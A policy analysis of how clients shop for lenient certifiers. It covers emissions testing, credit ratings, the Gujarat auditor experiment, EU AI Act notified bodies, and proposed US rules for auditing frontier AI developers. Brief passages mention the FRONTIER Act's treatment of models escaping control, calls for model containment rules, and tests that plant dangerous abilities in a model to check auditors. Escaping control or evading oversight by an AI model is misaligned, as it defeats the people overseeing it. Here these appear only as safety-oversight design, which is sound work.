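Car emissions tests provide a much larger sample and a simpler product. New York State licenses private garages to carry out the tests and fixes the price, at about $27 around New York City and $11 elsewhere, so garages can't compete on price. They earn far more from repairs than from tests, and want drivers to come back. *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) analysed 28 million tests at 11,423 garages from 2007 to 2010. After a failed test, a driver was 11% less likely to return to the same garage the following year.

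Each additional garage within 0.2 miles, about two city blocks, raised the pass rate by 0.09 percentage points after controls for the car's model, age and mileage. Since 7% of cars failed, each extra rival turned slightly more than 1% of failures into passes. Like the newcomers in commercial mortgage bonds, garages in their first year of testing responded more to nearby rivals than established garages did.

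To check whether garages in crowded areas had learned tricks from their neighbours, Bennett and colleagues looked at test garages that police forces, universities and other organisations use only for their own vehicles. These garages have no customers to lose, and their pass rates did not rise when other garages were nearby. The effect of competition was also stronger for older cars, whose tests are easier to manipulate by clearing stored fault codes.

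The average car was tested at a garage with 1.6 rivals that close. Removing all of them would have increased the number of failures by about 2%. That estimate understates the effect of competition, since drivers can travel further than two blocks, but it suggests that closing some garages would not have made the rest strict. Earlier studies of an older type of test, in California, Mexico and New York, estimated that garages fraudulently passed between 20% and 50% of the cars that should have failed.

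### Rivals that raised standards

A.M. Best was once the only agency rating US insurance companies. In *Information effect of entry into credit ratings market* (2012), Doherty, Kartasheva and Phillips studied what happened when S&P entered. S&P required more financial strength than A.M. Best for a similar grade, and the insurers that sought an S&P rating tended to be the stronger ones within each A.M. Best grade. Becker and Milbourn mention that an early draft of the paper found ratings became more informative, though that finding depended on a particular model of what each insurer's rating should have been.

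The insurers chose and paid S&P themselves. A strong insurer that shares an A grade with weaker ones gains from passing a harder test, provided its customers know the test is harder. S&P also already had a reputation from rating bonds, which is an advantage for an entrant in Camanho and colleagues' model. A manufacturer of an average hip implant has no similar reason to seek out a demanding notified body, because the CE mark looks much the same whichever body certified the implant.

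Egan-Jones entered the corporate bond market differently, by selling its ratings to investors. Han Xia (2014), in *Can investor-paid credit rating agencies improve the information quality of issuer-paid rating agencies?*, compared S&P's ratings of each company before and after Egan-Jones began covering it. Afterwards, S&P's ratings responded more to changes in the company's credit risk, and its rating changes carried more information. Egan-Jones chose which companies to cover, so other events may have prompted both agencies to pay more attention to them.

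Fitch competed with S&P for fees from the companies they rated, which reduced the value of S&P's reputation. Egan-Jones took no fees from those companies, but it made S&P's errors easier for investors to notice. *Truth-telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) cites Strobl and Xia, who compared an issuer-paid and an investor-paid agency's ratings of the same companies. The ratings differed more where the issuer-paid agency seemed to have more business at stake.

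The number of certifiers therefore seems to matter less than whom a new certifier has to please. Drivers want to pass, and garages passed more of them when they had to compete. Investors who subscribe to a rating want early warning of trouble, and strong insurers want a grade that weak insurers can't get. Stock analysts fit this pattern too. Becker and Milbourn cite work by Hong and Kacperczyk which found that competition had good effects among analysts, who earn their money indirectly from the fund managers who use their forecasts. Because the forecasts are short-term, the managers soon find out who was right.

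Investors don't always want strict ratings, however. Egan-Jones later drew heavy criticism for the private ratings it supplied to insurers, which can hold less capital against higher-rated investments.

### Assigned auditors in Gujarat

A regulator can take away clients' choice of certifier so that certifiers have less reason to please them. The best test of this comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories with high pollution potential have had to submit a yearly environmental audit since 1996. The factory hired and paid a private audit firm, which visited three times a year to measure pollutants in its waste water and chimney gases. Under the existing safeguards, audit firms needed a new certificate every two years, could audit a factory for at most three years in a row, and could lose their licence for false reports.

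Nobody trusted the audits. Factories paid about $480 for one on average, but Duflo and colleagues estimated that a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost about $800. Many auditors had evidently not taken all the measurements they reported.

Working with the state's pollution regulator, Duflo and colleagues put 473 factories around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat into a two-year experiment. They chose about half at random to come under new rules, and the other half went on hiring auditors as before. The new rules had four parts:

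1. The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random, and the factory had to accept it.

2. A central fund paid the auditor a flat fee of about $900, which covered the cost of the work and a small profit.

3. Engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks.

4. In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the colleges' readings. The most accurate half received $1,050 per audit, the next quarter $800 and the least accurate quarter $700.

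Near the end, the colleges also retested a sample of the factories still under the old rules, without warning the auditors. For soot and dust in chimney gases, auditors had reported that 7% of factories exceeded the legal limit, while the retests found that 59% did. Auditors placed 73% of factories between 75% and 100% of the limit, but the retests found only 19% in that range. Auditors who invented figures would tend to choose that range, because it shows compliance without looking too good.

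Across all pollutants, auditors under the old rules falsely reported compliance in 29% of readings. The new rules cut this by 23 percentage points, or about 80%. Some firms worked under both sets of rules at once, and the same firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report that a reading complied under the new rules. This suggests that the improvement didn't come just from better auditors joining the new scheme.

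About six months after the last audits, average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at factories under the new rules than at those under the old ones. Most of the improvement was in water pollution and at the dirtiest factories, which risked the most because the regulator reserved its harshest penalties for readings far above the limit. The share of readings within the limit hardly changed. Part of the average difference comes from a few extremely dirty factories under the old rules. Capping the most extreme readings reduces the difference to between 0.11 and 0.14. Duflo and colleagues argue against capping because those factories had long records of violations.

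The experiment tested the four parts only as a package because there were too few factories to test each one separately. Duflo and colleagues also doubt that some of the parts would work alone. An auditor assigned at random but paid too little would still invent readings. If factories still hired their own auditors, the auditors would have a reason to be known as lenient, even with retests. A generous fee without retests would not stop a factory from bribing the auditor.

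The retests and the accuracy pay probably each contributed to the improvement, so we can't credit all of it to assignment. Reported pollution under the new rules jumped by 0.26 standard deviations at the start of the second year, when pay began to depend on accuracy, with no similar jump at the other factories. Auditors who had recently been through a retest also reported more accurately at factories under the old rules.

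Pay alone can't explain the auditors' honesty either. Visiting a factory and taking samples cost an auditor about $520 more than making up the numbers, but the best-paid auditors received only $350 more than the worst-paid. Some auditors would have earned more by cheating, so they were presumably also afraid of losing their licence or their place in the scheme.

### The Franken amendment

Duflo and colleagues wrote in 2013 that they knew of no enacted reform that had fundamentally changed the incentives of third-party auditors. 3ie's *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India* reports that researchers later promoted the findings within Indian government agencies and at the US Environmental Protection Agency.

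The United States had come close to assigning rating agencies three years earlier. In May 2010 the Senate voted 64 to 35 for Senator Al Franken's amendment to the bill that became the Dodd-Frank Act. A board under the SEC would have chosen the agency that gave each structured finance bond its first rating. The issuer would still have paid for that rating, and could have bought more from agencies it chose.

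Even with that exception, the amendment would have weakened selective disclosure, because investors would have seen at least one rating from an agency the issuer had not picked. It would have done less about buyers who wanted a generous rating for regulatory reasons, because the issuer could still have shopped for the second one.

Senate and House negotiators dropped the amendment. The final Act required the SEC to study the idea and then set up an assignment system, but let the agency decide what was necessary and choose an alternative instead. The SEC published its study in December 2012 without recommending a particular system and held a public discussion in May 2013, but it has never created the board.

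### The costs of each alternative

If certifiers are assigned, companies can no longer pick a lenient one, but they have a reason to lobby whoever does the assigning instead, over which certifiers may join the pool, how the draw works and what counts as an error. In Gujarat, outside researchers ran the draw and raised the money for the fees. A permanent scheme would need a levy on the factories and an official to manage it, and the factories would have years to build a relationship with that official.

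Assigned certifiers may also put in less effort. Under a purely random draw, a careless agency gets as much work as a careful one, and no client can leave over slow service or poor analysis. Gujarat dealt with this through retests, which were possible because a college could measure the same chimney a few days later. Bond ratings are harder to check because, as Becker and Milbourn point out, agencies first rate many corporate bonds ten or even twenty years before they mature. A regulator would have to base pay or future assignments on reviews of the agency's files, and an agency can fool a file review more easily than a retest.

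A draw also needs enough qualified certifiers. Auditors in Gujarat applied for more work than the scheme had available, partly because it paid almost twice the usual price. When EU device makers were waiting more than a year for a certificate, assigning notified bodies would not have made those bodies less busy. If only three bodies are competent to assess a complex implant, the draw would be among those three, and it would achieve nothing if all of them were lenient. A company assigned an unreasonable certifier would also need a way to appeal, because it could no longer switch to another.

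A public monopoly removes shopping. Some US states test car emissions at their own stations, where inspectors don't need the driver's repair business, though most license private garages, hoping for better service and lower costs. But Gujarat's court introduced private audits in 1996 because government inspections were failing to enforce the pollution limits. The regulator there is responsible for about 20,000 factories. A single agency can be understaffed, slow or too close to the industry it inspects, and outsiders may take a long time to find out because they have no second opinion to compare.

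Investors have paid for ratings before. Becker and Milbourn cite Lawrence White's observation that the switch to issuer-pays coincided with the spread of cheap photocopying, which made it easy to read ratings without paying. Copying is even easier now. An agency that depends on subscribers may also hesitate to downgrade bonds they already own, because a downgrade may force them to report a loss.

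For many products, the people at risk couldn't pay the certifier themselves. People who breathe a city's exhaust fumes won't subscribe to a garage's test results, and a patient needs a hip implant perhaps once or twice in a lifetime. Someone would have to collect the money and choose the certifier for them, which amounts to assigning certifiers and again raises the question of who oversees the assigner.

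## Choosing a notified body under the EU AI Act

When an AI system needs an outside check under EU law, its provider (the company that sells it under its own name) usually picks and pays the notified body, as with medical devices. But most providers of systems that the AI Act classes as high-risk assess the systems themselves. The EU adopted the Act in 2024 and amended it in July 2026 through Regulation (EU) 2026/1744. The law firm Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) combines the two texts.

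### Which providers need one

Most companies that choose a notified body under the AI Act will probably be manufacturers that already use one. An AI system is high-risk if it is a safety component of a product, or is itself a product, for which EU law already requires an outside assessment of health and safety risks. Software for finding tumours in scans is a typical example. The notified body then checks the system against the AI Act's requirements as part of its usual assessment. Eleven product laws work this way, including those on medical devices, lifts and toys. Some of these laws let manufacturers assess their own products if they follow official standards. Manufacturers can still do this for a product containing high-risk AI, but only if they also follow standards or Commission specifications that cover all the AI Act's requirements.

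Machinery was on this list until the 2026 amendments, and the Commission must now write AI requirements into the machinery rules instead. TÜV-Verband's *EU-Beratungen zu MDR/IVDR* (2026) warned in September that the reform of the device rules might also take medical devices out of the AI Act. Device makers would still need a notified body, but it would no longer check the AI system against the Act.

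Other high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants or scores borrowers, are not part of a regulated product. Providers assess these systems themselves, with an exception for some biometric systems, which identify people at a distance, sort them by physical or other traits, or infer their emotions. The provider of a biometric system may assess it only if the provider has fully applied official European standards or, where available, specifications from the Commission. Otherwise it needs a notified body. The Commission can also require notified bodies for the non-biometric systems, but must first consider how well self-assessment works and whether notified bodies have enough capacity.

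Providers of biometric systems can't choose their assessor if police, immigration or asylum authorities or EU institutions will use the system, because a public authority then acts as the notified body. The 2026 amendments added another exception for systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose AI model, or that form part of a very large online platform or search engine. If such a system needs an outside assessment, the provider applies to the Commission, which entrusts the work to a notified body and can withdraw it if the body does it badly.

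The provider still pays that notified body directly. The arrangement resembles the Franken amendment's plan for rating agencies, but is weaker than the Gujarat scheme, which also had random assignment and retests. It also covers few companies. A start-up that builds an emotion recognition system on a model licensed from someone else still chooses its own notified body. Notified bodies assess high-risk systems, which may be built on general-purpose models, but they don't assess the models themselves.

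### Refusals and withdrawn applications

The AI Act does not expressly require a provider to declare past refusals or withdrawals. Under Annex VII, the provider only has to state in writing that it has not filed the same application with another notified body. This requirement mainly prevents parallel applications. The wording might also cover an earlier application that has ended, but a provider that has revised its documents can argue that its application is new.

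The device regulation goes further on most points:

| Question | Medical devices | Biometric AI systems |
|---|---|---|
| Can a company apply to two notified bodies at once? | No | No, under the Annex VII declaration |
| Must it declare an earlier refusal? | Yes | Not expressly |
| Must it declare an earlier withdrawal? | Yes | Not expressly |
| Do other notified bodies learn of a refusal? | Yes | Yes |
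| Do they learn of a withdrawn application? | Yes | The Act doesn't require it |
| Can the public see refusals? | Only those after a full assessment | The Act doesn't require it |
| May a notified body advertise itself as less strict? | No | The Act has no specific ban |
| Do foreign inspectors examine a body before its designation? | Yes | The Act doesn't require it |
| Are there rules for a company that wants to move its certificate? | Yes | Only if its notified body closes or loses its status |

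The right-hand column matters most for biometric systems. It doesn't apply to AI medical devices, because their manufacturers follow the device procedure, including its duty to disclose refusals and withdrawals. For other products, the requirements depend on the product law that covers them.

Article 45 partly makes up for the missing declaration. A notified body that refuses a certificate must inform the other notified bodies and its national authority. It must also share relevant information about negative results with bodies that assess similar systems. A second notified body may therefore learn more about a refusal from the first than the provider would have volunteered.

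But Article 45 covers only refusals and changes to existing certificates. Suppose a provider expects notified body A to refuse its emotion recognition system and plans to try notified body B next. If the provider waits for A's refusal, B will hear about it. If the provider withdraws its application first, neither A nor the provider has a clear duty to tell B, so B can end up assessing the system with no warning to look harder.

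If a notified body refuses to certify a system because of the data used to train it, the provider must retrain the system before applying for a new assessment, so it can't take the same system to another body. This clause is stricter than anything in the device rules described earlier, and it also applies to AI in regulated products. However, the Act doesn't specify how much retraining is enough, and a provider can avoid the clause by withdrawing its application before the refusal.

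The Act also requires an appeal procedure against notified bodies' decisions. A provider with a good system can therefore challenge a refusal it thinks was wrong instead of looking for a more lenient assessor.

### Independence and supervision

Notified bodies must be independent of the provider, its competitors and anyone else with an economic interest in the system. They may not offer consultancy that conflicts with their independence. If they use subcontractors or subsidiaries, they remain fully responsible for the work and must inform their national authority. These rules would have covered much of what undercover reporters heard from the Czech notified body's Korean partner in 2012. The Act does not specifically ban fees that depend on the result, but such fees would be hard to reconcile with the notified body's general duty of impartiality.

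The weakest point is probably how a body gets its status. A national authority assesses the applicant and notifies the Commission and the other member states, which have two weeks to object if the applicant has an accreditation certificate and two months if the applicant relies on other documents. They don't have to visit the applicant. The joint inspections of 2013 found faults at medical device notified bodies that had satisfied their national authorities, and a review of documents would probably have missed many of these faults. Bodies that apply under the medical device rules and the AI Act together may face closer scrutiny, because the device rules require a joint inspection.

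The Commission has more power after designation. It must investigate when there is reason to doubt a notified body's competence. If the body no longer meets the requirements and its national authority fails to act, the Commission can suspend or withdraw the designation. This limits how long a country can protect a lenient notified body, but only once someone notices the problem.

### Dates and the state of designation

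The high-risk rules were due to apply from August 2026. A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) lists the amended dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, including biometric ones, and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Notified bodies that already work under the product laws must apply for designation under the AI Act by 28 January 2028.

Systems on the market before these dates need to comply only if their design later changes significantly. Those meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even if their design doesn't change. A company worried about a strict assessor may therefore find it easier to launch before these dates than to look for a more lenient assessor.

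As of December 2026, probably no or almost no notified bodies have been designated under the AI Act. Earlier in the year, two certification companies announced accreditations from the Dutch accreditation council, both covering biometric systems. DEKRA's *Standards for Trustworthy and Compliant AI* describes the company as the first laboratory accredited under the Act, and BSI (2026) announced a temporary accreditation in March.

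Accreditation only certifies that a company is competent. Before the company can act as a notified body, a national authority must designate it and give other countries time to object. Biometric Update's *Dekra to conduct conformity assessment on high-risk biometric systems under AI Act* nonetheless described DEKRA as "officially authorized". BSI's *EU AI Act Conformity Assessments* calls BSI an accredited certification body, not a notified body.

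In May 2026 Team-NB, the association of notified bodies for medical devices, warned that designation might not begin until early 2027 because it depended on further EU and national legislation. It complained that legislators had left almost two years largely unused, and predicted bottlenecks and differences between countries. Team-NB's members would benefit from easier designation, but there is other evidence of delay. Germany's law to implement the Act cleared the upper house only in July 2026, according to TÜV-Verband's *KI-MIG* (2026).

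The most recent designation under the device regulation took 745 days. An AI designation that began in January 2027 and took as long would end in January 2029, after both deadlines. Existing notified bodies may well be designated faster because they can reuse documents from their other designations. The amended Act also lets them assess AI in regulated products under their existing status if authorities have already checked their independence and their competence in AI. But Team-NB thinks device notified bodies may still need a new designation. Biometric systems have no established group of notified bodies.

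### How much shopping to expect

The AI Act has no certification record yet, so any forecast relies on inference from the Act's text and from other markets. Most providers that need a notified body will choose and pay it, so they will have the opportunity to shop.

Notified bodies also have plenty of room to disagree. The preamble to the amending regulation, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), acknowledges that technical standards are late. Without them, notified bodies must interpret general requirements, such as an appropriate level of accuracy. Suppose a face recognition system wrongly matches one in 1,000 people from one ethnic group and four in 1,000 from another. Of two honest notified bodies, one might demand retraining and the other might accept a warning in the instructions.

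Notified bodies may also differ in how thoroughly they examine a system. A notified body can ask for more tests, and must run its own if it isn't satisfied with the provider's. But it can get access to the trained model only if other reasonable means have failed. A body that is easily satisfied may never get as far as requesting access, and it would be difficult to show that it had broken a rule.

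For biometric systems, the standards also affect who needs a certificate. A provider must use a notified body only if no suitable standard exists or the provider hasn't fully applied one. Notified bodies will therefore get many of these cases when they have the least guidance. Once good standards exist, providers that follow them can assess themselves, and some will do so to avoid a strict assessor. Those that still pay for a certificate may do so to impress customers. They could prefer a demanding notified body, as strong insurers preferred S&P when it entered their market, but only if customers know which bodies are demanding.

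Refusals will be hard to find out about. For many biometric systems, an EU database will show the certificate and the name of the notified body, but the Act doesn't require it to list refusals. The buyer may be a shop or an employer, while the people who suffer from a false match usually had no say in the purchase and, like patients, can't discount a doubtful certificate.

A lenient notified body could lose its designation, which would also hurt its clients. Their certificates would generally remain valid for nine months, and only if the authorities confirmed that the systems posed no risk and another notified body took responsibility for them. The penalty is serious, but authorities may not discover the leniency. False matches spread across many shops or offices are easier to overlook than a series of failed hip implants, and the Act does not provide for routine retests by outsiders like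 those that expose lenient ship certifiers.

At first, scarcity will probably limit certifier shopping more than the rules will, because a notified body with more applicants than it can take gains little by pleasing a difficult client. Taylor (2025), in *Euro Roundup*, reported that Team-NB already feared that a shortage of notified bodies could hinder the Act. Providers' choice is also limited because the amended Act has separate designation codes for different types of product and AI technology. The maker of a diagnostic tool based on generative AI, for example, will need a body with the right codes for both.

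Providers can do some shopping even with only two notified bodies, and the shortage of notified bodies may not last. Notified bodies for medical devices had more work than they could handle in the early 2020s and have since been cutting staff. If AI certification follows the same course, notified bodies will have more incentive to cater to clients when the first certificates come up for renewal, a few years after 2028. Certificates last at most four years for biometric systems and five for AI in products.

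The shortage could also do lasting harm if national authorities respond by approving weak applicants, which could keep issuing certificates long after the queue has cleared.

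## Choosing an auditor for frontier AI developers

EU notified bodies don't assess general-purpose AI models. Frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable of these models, still have a lot of say over whether outsiders examine their safety work and which outsiders do.

Anyone can test a model that is on sale, but a thorough assessment also requires access to training records, internal systems and staff. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, report that most outside assessments rely on public information and publicly available products. When a developer gives deeper access, it usually negotiates a separate contract with the assessor, and the public rarely sees the terms. The developer can also strongly influence when the assessment happens, what it covers and whether the results are published. A reader of a favourable report therefore often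 can't tell whether a less favourable one exists.

Assessors of frontier AI include research organisations such as METR and Apollo Research, and government bodies such as the UK AI Security Institute, which taxpayers fund. METR has said that it doesn't charge developers for its evaluations, though it has accepted free model access and computing credits. An assessor that charges nothing still depends on the developer, which can give it less access after a critical report. An assessor that loses access can test only what customers can use, whereas a credit rating agency that loses a client can still rate the company from its published accounts.

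Brundage and colleagues describe four levels of assurance for AI audits, and the best current assessments reach only the first. At the second level, auditors would see more of the developer's confidential information, rely less on its statements and examine the whole company as well as its models. At the fourth, they could rule out serious deception by the developer, but the third and fourth levels are not yet technically possible.

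### What the FRONTIER Act would require

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would require large developers in the United States to undergo outside audits. Representative Jay Obernolte, a Republican, introduced it on 23 July 2026 as H.R. 9925 with five original cosponsors from both parties, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026).

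Developers with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years would have to publish a framework of procedures for managing catastrophic risks. Each year they would hire an outside auditor to check whether they had followed it. The developer could not make the auditor's fee depend on the result, and neither could have a financial interest in the other.

Developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years would also have to hire an independent verification organisation (IVO), a private body licensed by the Department of Commerce. The IVO would judge whether the framework and the developer's safeguards were good enough, including for models the developer used only internally. The bill leaves conflict-of-interest rules for IVOs to later regulations, so its ban on fees that depend on the result covers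 the yearly compliance audit but not the IVO's assessment.

A risk counts as catastrophic if one incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must involve a model helping to make a weapon, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping control. Safeguards are adequate if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk.

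Honest independent verification organizations (IVOs) could easily disagree about whether a model's safeguards are adequate. Suppose a model is expected to bring $5 billion in benefits, and the disaster people fear would cost $100 billion. One IVO estimates a 2% chance of that disaster, an expected loss of $2 billion, and finds the safeguards adequate. Another estimates an 8% chance, an expected loss of $8 billion, and finds them inadequate. There may be no past disasters to check either estimate against.

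The IVO would report at least every six months and would have to send each report to the government and the developer at the same time. A developer therefore could not keep an unfavourable report secret by dropping the IVO, as a bond issuer can with a preliminary rating. The developer would have 14 days to tell the IVO how it planned to fix any problems, and the IVO would then have seven days to give an opinion on whether the plan was adequate. The developer would have to pass this opinion to the government, and publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days of receiving the report.

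If new information invalidated an earlier favourable finding, the IVO would have to report this within seven days. If it found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. The Secretary could then suspend the model.

A developer could release a model without a favourable report, whereas a manufacturer needs a notified body's certificate to sell a hip implant. This makes a lenient IVO less valuable to a developer. A bad report could still put off customers and investors or help someone suing the developer, and the regulations might require some corrections.

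### Licences and lawsuits

An applicant for a licence would have to show that it was independent of the AI industry and submit a plan with the tests and methods it proposed to use. The government would have to find every part of the plan adequate. It would have to revoke the licence if the IVO lost its independence, departed seriously from its plan, used obsolete methods, or had verified models that turned out to have inadequate safeguards.

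An IVO would keep its licence in that last case if it had reported the weakness and recommended adequate corrections that the developer failed to make. This protection is sensible, but it also gives an IVO a reason to record even its smallest doubts, much as rating agencies seem to have become more cautious after the Dodd-Frank Act.

Losing its licence would be almost the only penalty an IVO faced. The bill forbids an IVO from knowingly making material misrepresentations, but its fines for breaking the verification rules, up to $1 million a day, apply only to developers. A licensed IVO would be immune from lawsuits over catastrophes caused by models it had assessed. The only exception is for death or serious injury caused by the IVO's wilful misconduct, which the victim would have to prove by clear and convincing evidence. Even if the IVO had lied, a company that lost $2 billion in a cyberattack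 could not sue it.

There is a reasonable case for some immunity, because one catastrophe could cost far more than any IVO owned, and few organisations might apply for a licence if an honest mistake could bankrupt them. Brundage and colleagues also want legal protection for auditors, but only if they follow best practices, and they warn against leaving a gap in liability. The bill's immunity requires only that the IVO was licensed at the time of the assessment.

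The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, would report every year on the number of IVOs, their capacity, barriers to entry and their independence from the AI industry. The reports could reveal a market in which two or three IVOs depended on a few clients. The bill doesn't require the office to compare how strict the IVOs are.

The FRONTIER Act is still a bill, and its text may change. In August, *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* (Kelley, 2026) reported that Representative Suhas Subramanyam wanted a committee to take up the bill in September. He also wanted to add rules on containing models, after an incident involving OpenAI and the AI platform Hugging Face. In November, three House members published the outline of a separate bipartisan proposal, according to *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan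 AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026).

### Leaving a strict IVO

The U.S. House of Representatives bill has no rule on replacing an IVO. A developer would not have to explain why it switched, tell the new IVO what the old one found, or accept an IVO the government chose. By contrast, a U.S. listed company that changes its financial auditor must publicly disclose any disagreements with the old one.

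Suppose a developer hires IVO A in January, and A's first report is due by July. In May, A's staff say that they will probably find the safeguards inadequate. The developer dismisses A in June and hires B, whose staff had sounded more relaxed in an earlier conversation. A has not yet sent the government a report, and the bill doesn't require a final one when an engagement ends. A device maker can similarly withdraw its application before a notified body refuses it, but other notified bodies would learn of the withdrawal.

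If the developer waits until July, the government receives A's report and can compare it with B's. B can also ask to see A's report, because the developer must keep reports for five years and give its IVO any information reasonably necessary for the assessment. Shopping after a report would therefore be risky, much more so than shopping before the first report or before any contract.

The Department of Commerce could close much of this gap without a change to the bill, which lets it write any other rules reasonably necessary for overseeing IVOs. It could require both parties to explain a dismissal and the departing IVO to hand over its unfinished findings. But a rule about dismissals would not cover conversations before a developer hires an IVO.

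The bill also lets the government order an extra assessment at any time, for example to check an IVO's findings. The government may require the developer to obtain one, or require "a licensed IVO" to prepare a report. The second option seems to let the government send an IVO that the developer didn't choose, though the bill doesn't specify who would pay. This is the closest the bill comes to assigning assessors, and if the government ordered these assessments at random, they would resemble the retests in Gujarat.

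### State laws and bills

Several states have considered IVOs too. Connecticut enacted a pilot in spring 2026, California's SB 813 failed in the 2026 session, and Virginia told a state commission to study the idea. The AI Frontiers essay *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* compares the state plans with the federal bill.

| | FRONTIER Act | Connecticut's pilot | California's SB 813 |
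|---|---|---|---|
| Status | Federal bill | Law | Failed |
| Who approves the verifiers | Department of Commerce | The state's consumer protection department, up to five | The state attorney general |
| Why a developer would use one | The largest developers must | Certification helps it in court | Meeting the verifier's standards would have shielded it from tort liability |
| Who chooses the verifier | The developer | Typically the developer | Typically the developer |

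Under SB 813, developers could have gained a lot from a lenient verifier. A developer facing a possible $1 billion lawsuit would pay well for a certificate that blocked it, even if nobody believed the certificate. Insurers buy generous private ratings for a similar reason. Connecticut's certificates are worth less because they don't fully protect the company, but companies could still choose among up to five approved IVOs. The federal bill doesn't shield developers from liability, but it does give immunity to IVOs, which victims might otherwise sue for careless assessments.

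California, New York and Illinois have also enacted frontier AI laws, which AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes as centred on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. The FRONTIER Act would stop states from imposing new requirements on developers for audits and independent verification. Connecticut's pilot might survive, since it seems to offer companies a benefit rather than impose a duty.

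### The conditions for shopping in AI audits

Nobody has measured certifier shopping by AI developers, and no licensed IVO has yet assessed a developer under the federal bill. Developers' influence over access and publication is documented, as are the bill's rules, but the prediction that AI auditors would become lenient to keep clients rests on evidence from bond ratings, financial audits and car emissions tests.

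| Condition for shopping | Frontier AI in late 2026 | Under the FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|
| The client chooses the certifier | Usually, and it can often refuse an assessment altogether | Yes, among licensed IVOs |
| The client pays | Sometimes, and it also controls access | Yes, but it must give its IVO access |
| Certifiers differ in judgment or standards | Yes, methods are immature | Yes, each IVO proposes its own methods |
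| Unfavourable opinions stay hidden | Often | The government sees finished reports but not early conversations |
| Users cannot or do not discount | Partly; customers can be sceptical, but bystanders can't protect themselves | Much the same |
| A lenient certifier loses little | Probably, apart from its reputation | It could lose its licence but would rarely face a lawsuit |

The duty to give access could matter as much as the reporting rules. A developer could no longer punish its IVO by withholding documents, and the IVO would have to describe any serious limits on its work in its report. But only a hired IVO would have a right of access, so a strict IVO that lost all its clients could not keep assessing them as an outsider.

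Developers have more room to shop than issuers of ordinary corporate bonds because AI auditing lacks agreed standards. According to *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026), a guide from the Center for Democracy and Technology, it is very hard to build tests that measure what assessors want to know, and there is little agreement on the main risks. If two IVOs use government-approved methods and only one finds signs that a model helps with bioweapons, the other may have been lenient, or it may have used a weaker test in good faith.

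Paired assessments and planted faults would be easier to arrange for AI models than for bonds or medical devices, because a regulator could give several IVOs access to the same model, sometimes with a dangerous ability planted in it, and compare what they found. These tests would still reveal little about favours for large clients if the IVOs knew they were being tested.

### A market with a handful of clients

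The largest difference from other certification markets may be the small number of clients. The thresholds for requiring an IVO are so high that only a few companies would meet them. An IVO with five equal clients would get 20% of its revenue from each. To stay within the SEC's 10% limit for rating agencies, an IVO that did no other work would need at least eleven equal clients, and there may not be eleven companies large enough to need one.

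Suppose an IVO with five equal clients doubts that one client's safeguards are adequate. If it reports its doubts, there is a probability q that the client leaves. If it keeps quiet, there is a probability d that the government finds out and revokes its licence, which costs it all five clients. Ignoring everything else, it does better by keeping quiet when

d < q/5

If q is 50%, keeping quiet pays whenever the chance of losing the licence is below 10%.

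If five IVOs had one client each, keeping quiet would be profitable whenever d was below q, which is 50% in this example. Each IVO would have less future business to lose with its licence, as in the models in which competition makes rating agencies more lenient. With a single IVO, q would be close to zero, because a client would have to hire an IVO and could not find another. But the IVO could also be slow or careless without losing clients.

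Large certification or accounting firms would depend less on any one developer because they have other income. UL Solutions, a product testing company with which one of Brundage's co-authors is affiliated, is the kind of firm that might apply to be an auditor. But a large firm might also want to sell the developer other services, so a limit on the share of revenue that counts only verification fees would miss part of the problem.

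Catastrophes would rarely expose a lenient IVO. If a model with inadequate safeguards has a 1% chance of causing one while it is in use, that chance is far too small to deter the IVO in the example. The government would have to look for bad assessments before anything went wrong. If it checked a random fifth of reports and caught half of the lenient ones it checked, d would rise to about 11%, just enough to make honesty more profitable than leniency.

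The government would also have to be willing to revoke an IVO's licence. If there were only two IVOs, revoking one's licence would send all its clients to the other, which might not have enough staff to take them. A government that depends on an IVO to oversee several of the most important AI companies may prefer a quiet warning to revocation. A partial penalty, such as a ban on new clients, might be a more credible threat, and regulators imposed such bans on some medical device notified bodies.

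### Competing IVOs and the case for an overseer

The legal scholar Gillian Hadfield developed regulatory markets, the proposal behind most of these bills. According to AI Frontiers, governments would set the safety outcomes they wanted and license private regulators, and AI developers would have to buy oversight from one of them. Supporters argue that officials understand frontier models less well than the developers do, and that detailed rules would soon be out of date. Private regulators could work closer to the technology and compete to find better methods.

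The nonprofit Fathom has turned a related proposal by the policy analyst Dean Ball into model legislation and backed SB 813. Fathom praises the FRONTIER Act for setting one public standard, licensing competing IVOs, and letting the government revoke the licence of an IVO whose work proves inadequate.

These are good arguments for keeping test methods out of legislation, but they don't show that IVOs would compete on the quality of their tests. A developer may prefer an IVO with better tests, to find dangerous flaws before its customers do, but it may also prefer one that is fast, cheap or easily satisfied. Some developers might want a strict IVO, as strong insurers wanted S&P, but only if customers could tell which IVOs were strict.

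In *Both Eyes Open* (2023), Paolo Bova, Alessandro Di Stefano and The Anh Han use game theory to model how companies and private regulators adapt to each other under Hadfield's proposal. They warn against paying regulators only for catching unsafe behaviour. If regulators invest in good tests, companies behave more safely, so there is less to catch and the tests stop paying for themselves. Regulators then spend less on testing, and companies can take risks again.

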